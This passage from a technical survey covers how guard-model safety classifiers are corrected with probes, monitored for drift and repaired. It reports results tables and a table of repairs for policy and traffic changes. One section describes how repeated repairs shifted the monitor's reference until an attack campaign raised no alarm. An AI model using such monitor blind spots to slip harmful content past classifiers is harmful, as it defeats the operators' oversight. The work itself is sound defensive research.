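*Regime-Conditional Verification* uses the guard model's internal state to correct its verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu train small linear probes to estimate the probability that a verdict is correct under the operator's own policy. The guard model stays the same. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and another handles "unsafe" ones. A feature such as graphic wording can make a "safe" verdict more doubtful and an "unsafe" verdict more credible, so one set of weights can't serve both well. If Y is the verdict, Z the internal state and c_Y(Z) the probe's estimate, the rule is

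$$\text{final verdict} = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } c_Y(Z) \ge 0.5 \\ \text{the opposite of } Y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared probe in all 60 comparisons, by average margins of 0.8 to 5.3 points. The separate probes' estimates were well calibrated on held-out data of the same kind, with an expected calibration error of 1.1% to 1.4%.

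An AI judge, GPT-5-Nano, produced the policy labels by applying a written policy to every exchange. The probes were trained on these labels, so testing them against the judge favours them. Sandoval and Topcu therefore also compared the corrected verdicts with the datasets' human labels, which they had not used in training. The table gives percentages before and after correction. Beaver is a classifier from the developers of BeaverTails.

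| Classifier | Dataset | Agreement with AI judge | Agreement with human labels | Safe exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | SafeRLHF | 78.7 → 92.0 | 81.3 → 91.6 | 1.8 → 8.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | SafeRLHF | 86.4 → 92.6 | 89.2 → 92.2 | 4.9 → 8.0 |
| WildGuard | SafeRLHF | 90.6 → 93.2 | 91.7 → 92.3 | 12.0 → 6.7 |
| Beaver | WildGuard | 89.8 → 93.3 | 90.3 → 93.8 | 0.5 → 2.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | 92.3 → 94.3 | 95.0 → 94.6 | 4.1 → 2.6 |
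| WildGuard | WildGuard | 93.2 → 94.5 | 98.7 → 95.7 | 3.8 → 2.6 |

Agreement with the judge rose in every row, most for Beaver on SafeRLHF (from 0.787 to 0.920). Agreement with the human labels rose in four rows and fell in two. The judge matched those labels on 92% of SafeRLHF and 93% of the WildGuard data, and the corrections moved the classifiers towards that level, raising agreement that was below it and lowering agreement that was above it. WildGuard had been trained on many of the same human labels, so its agreement with them had the most room to fall. Some disagreement with the human labels may be legitimate, since the annotators weren't applying this operator's policy, but a probe will copy its judge's mistakes along with the policy.

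The added-clause test used the earlier rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not been trained on this rule. On SafeRLHF, the probes raised the two classifiers' recall on the new clause to within 1.8 points of their recall on clauses they had been trained on. WildGuard, whose training already covered the rule, gained almost nothing. For Beaver, the probes recovered missed violations of the new clause at about the same rate as other missed violations, so its gain reflects a general correction rather than one specific to the clause.

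The probes learned the new clause from labelled examples, so the operator would need new examples after the next revision. Training and calibration used 80% of each dataset, or about 9,400 to 13,100 labels. Collecting that many is cheap with an AI judge but expensive with people. With a guard model that takes a written policy as input, the operator only needs to edit the policy, though such models often fail to apply the edited version.

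### Alarms, audits and repairs

The same probes can monitor traffic. If "safe" verdicts look doubtful more often than usual, harmful content may be slipping through. Sandoval and Topcu tested this by withholding ten categories of harm from the probes' training and gradually raising each category's share of traffic from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the withheld category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, and gave 14 false alarms on 90 clean streams. A KS test on Llama Guard 3's ordinary scores also detected the shift in all 100 runs, at a median of 13.4%, with no false alarms. An operator who only wants an alarm can use the KS test, which is simpler.

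The probes' advantage is clearer after an alarm, when the operator labels 300 recent exchanges and uses them to update the probes. The operator then tests the update on another 300 labelled exchanges. It passes if recall is no more than five points below its level before the drift and over-blocking is no more than five points above. If it fails, the operator labels more exchanges for updating, up to a total of 1,200, in addition to the 300 for testing. The update passed within this limit in 79 of 100 drift episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt, and the median number of labels used was 600. When labelling was limited only by the size of the dataset, the update passed in 87 episodes.

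The update improved recall in only 44 of the 79 episodes counted as repaired. In the other 35, the old probes had recall at least as high as the new ones, so the old probes would have met the recall standard without the update. The test is also noisy, because the standard error on recall is three to seven points and the tolerance is five.

Episodes that fail go to fine-tuning, which Sandoval and Topcu tried once. It raised Llama Guard 3's recall by 6.3 points but pushed over-blocking past the limit in four of five runs. Refitting the probes brought over-blocking back down. But on a larger test set of 2,820 exchanges, the original classifier with refitted probes also passed, so the fine-tuning may not have been necessary.

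Repeated repairs can cause the monitor to miss attacks, because after each one the new mix of traffic becomes its reference for what is normal. In one chain of four successful repairs, attack material came to make up more than half of the reference traffic, and the fifth attack campaign triggered no alarm. An operator can limit this risk by keeping the original reference and periodically comparing current traffic against it.

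None of these episodes changed the policy or replaced only the response model. The method also needs access to the guard model's internal state. When the probes had only the guard model's confidence score, they recovered 10 to 48 points fewer of the unsafe exchanges the classifier had missed.

### When the operator sees only verdicts

Some commercial guard models return only a verdict, and privacy rules may stop anyone from reading the traffic. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict from the text and the verdict whether a guard model was right. They evaluated these models with leave-one-dataset-out testing on 13 datasets.

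The predictions could rank verdicts on a new dataset, with an average AUROC of up to 0.78. An operator who accepted only the most trusted 24% to 36% of verdicts, depending on the guard model, could have kept the error rate among them to 10%. But the predictions' best expected calibration error (ECE) was 20.6%, so averaging them to estimate the guard model's accuracy would have been unsafe.

GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples, did better than the trained models. It correctly judged whether Granite Guardian's verdict was right or wrong in 84% of cases, although only 58% of the verdicts were right. But calling a "safe" verdict wrong is the same as calling the text unsafe, so this may only mean that GPT-5.4 is a better classifier than a guard model with two billion parameters.

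### Choosing a repair

As the proof about unlabelled data showed, monitoring without labels can't detect a pure policy change. Operators therefore also need fresh labels on a regular random sample of all traffic. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, a sample of about 250 exchanges has an 80% chance of revealing the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Counting wrong verdicts with confidence above 90%, as Lek and colleagues do, is also useful because reviewers rarely see them. Qwen3Guard made substantially more of these errors than Lek and colleagues' own model.

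The table lists a signal and a repair for each change. The label counts are rough guides. The 300 labels for estimating prevalence allow an error of about five percentage points, and the range for refitting probes is based on new categories of harm, not new response models.

| Change | Signal that can reveal it | Labels needed | Cheapest adequate repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: the severity line moves | The company's record of the revision; the same sample labelled under both policies | A few hundred under the new policy | A new threshold, then Platt scaling |
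| Policy: a clause or exception is added or removed | The company's record of the revision; the same sample labelled under both policies | A few hundred to check an edited policy text; around 10,000 to train new probes | Edit the policy text if the classifier follows it reliably; otherwise train a probe for each verdict |
| Policy: reviewers read an unchanged clause differently | Old items labelled again by current reviewers | A few hundred | Write the new reading into the policy, then repair as for a new clause |
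| Response source: only the share of harmful responses changes | A shift in scores; stable AUROC on labelled responses | About 300 to measure the new prevalence | Prior correction |
| Response source: confidence is wrong but ranking holds | Worse ECE but stable AUROC on labelled responses | At least 100 from the new source | Temperature scaling, or Platt scaling if the two verdicts need different corrections |
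| Response source: the classifier confuses safe and unsafe responses | Lower AUROC on labelled responses | 600 to 1,500 | Refit the probes; fine-tune the classifier if that fails |
| Benchmark: new prompts, responses and labels | A shift in inputs or scores; samples from both benchmarks labelled under one policy | A few hundred from each benchmark | None if live traffic and policy are unchanged; otherwise the repair for whichever part changed |
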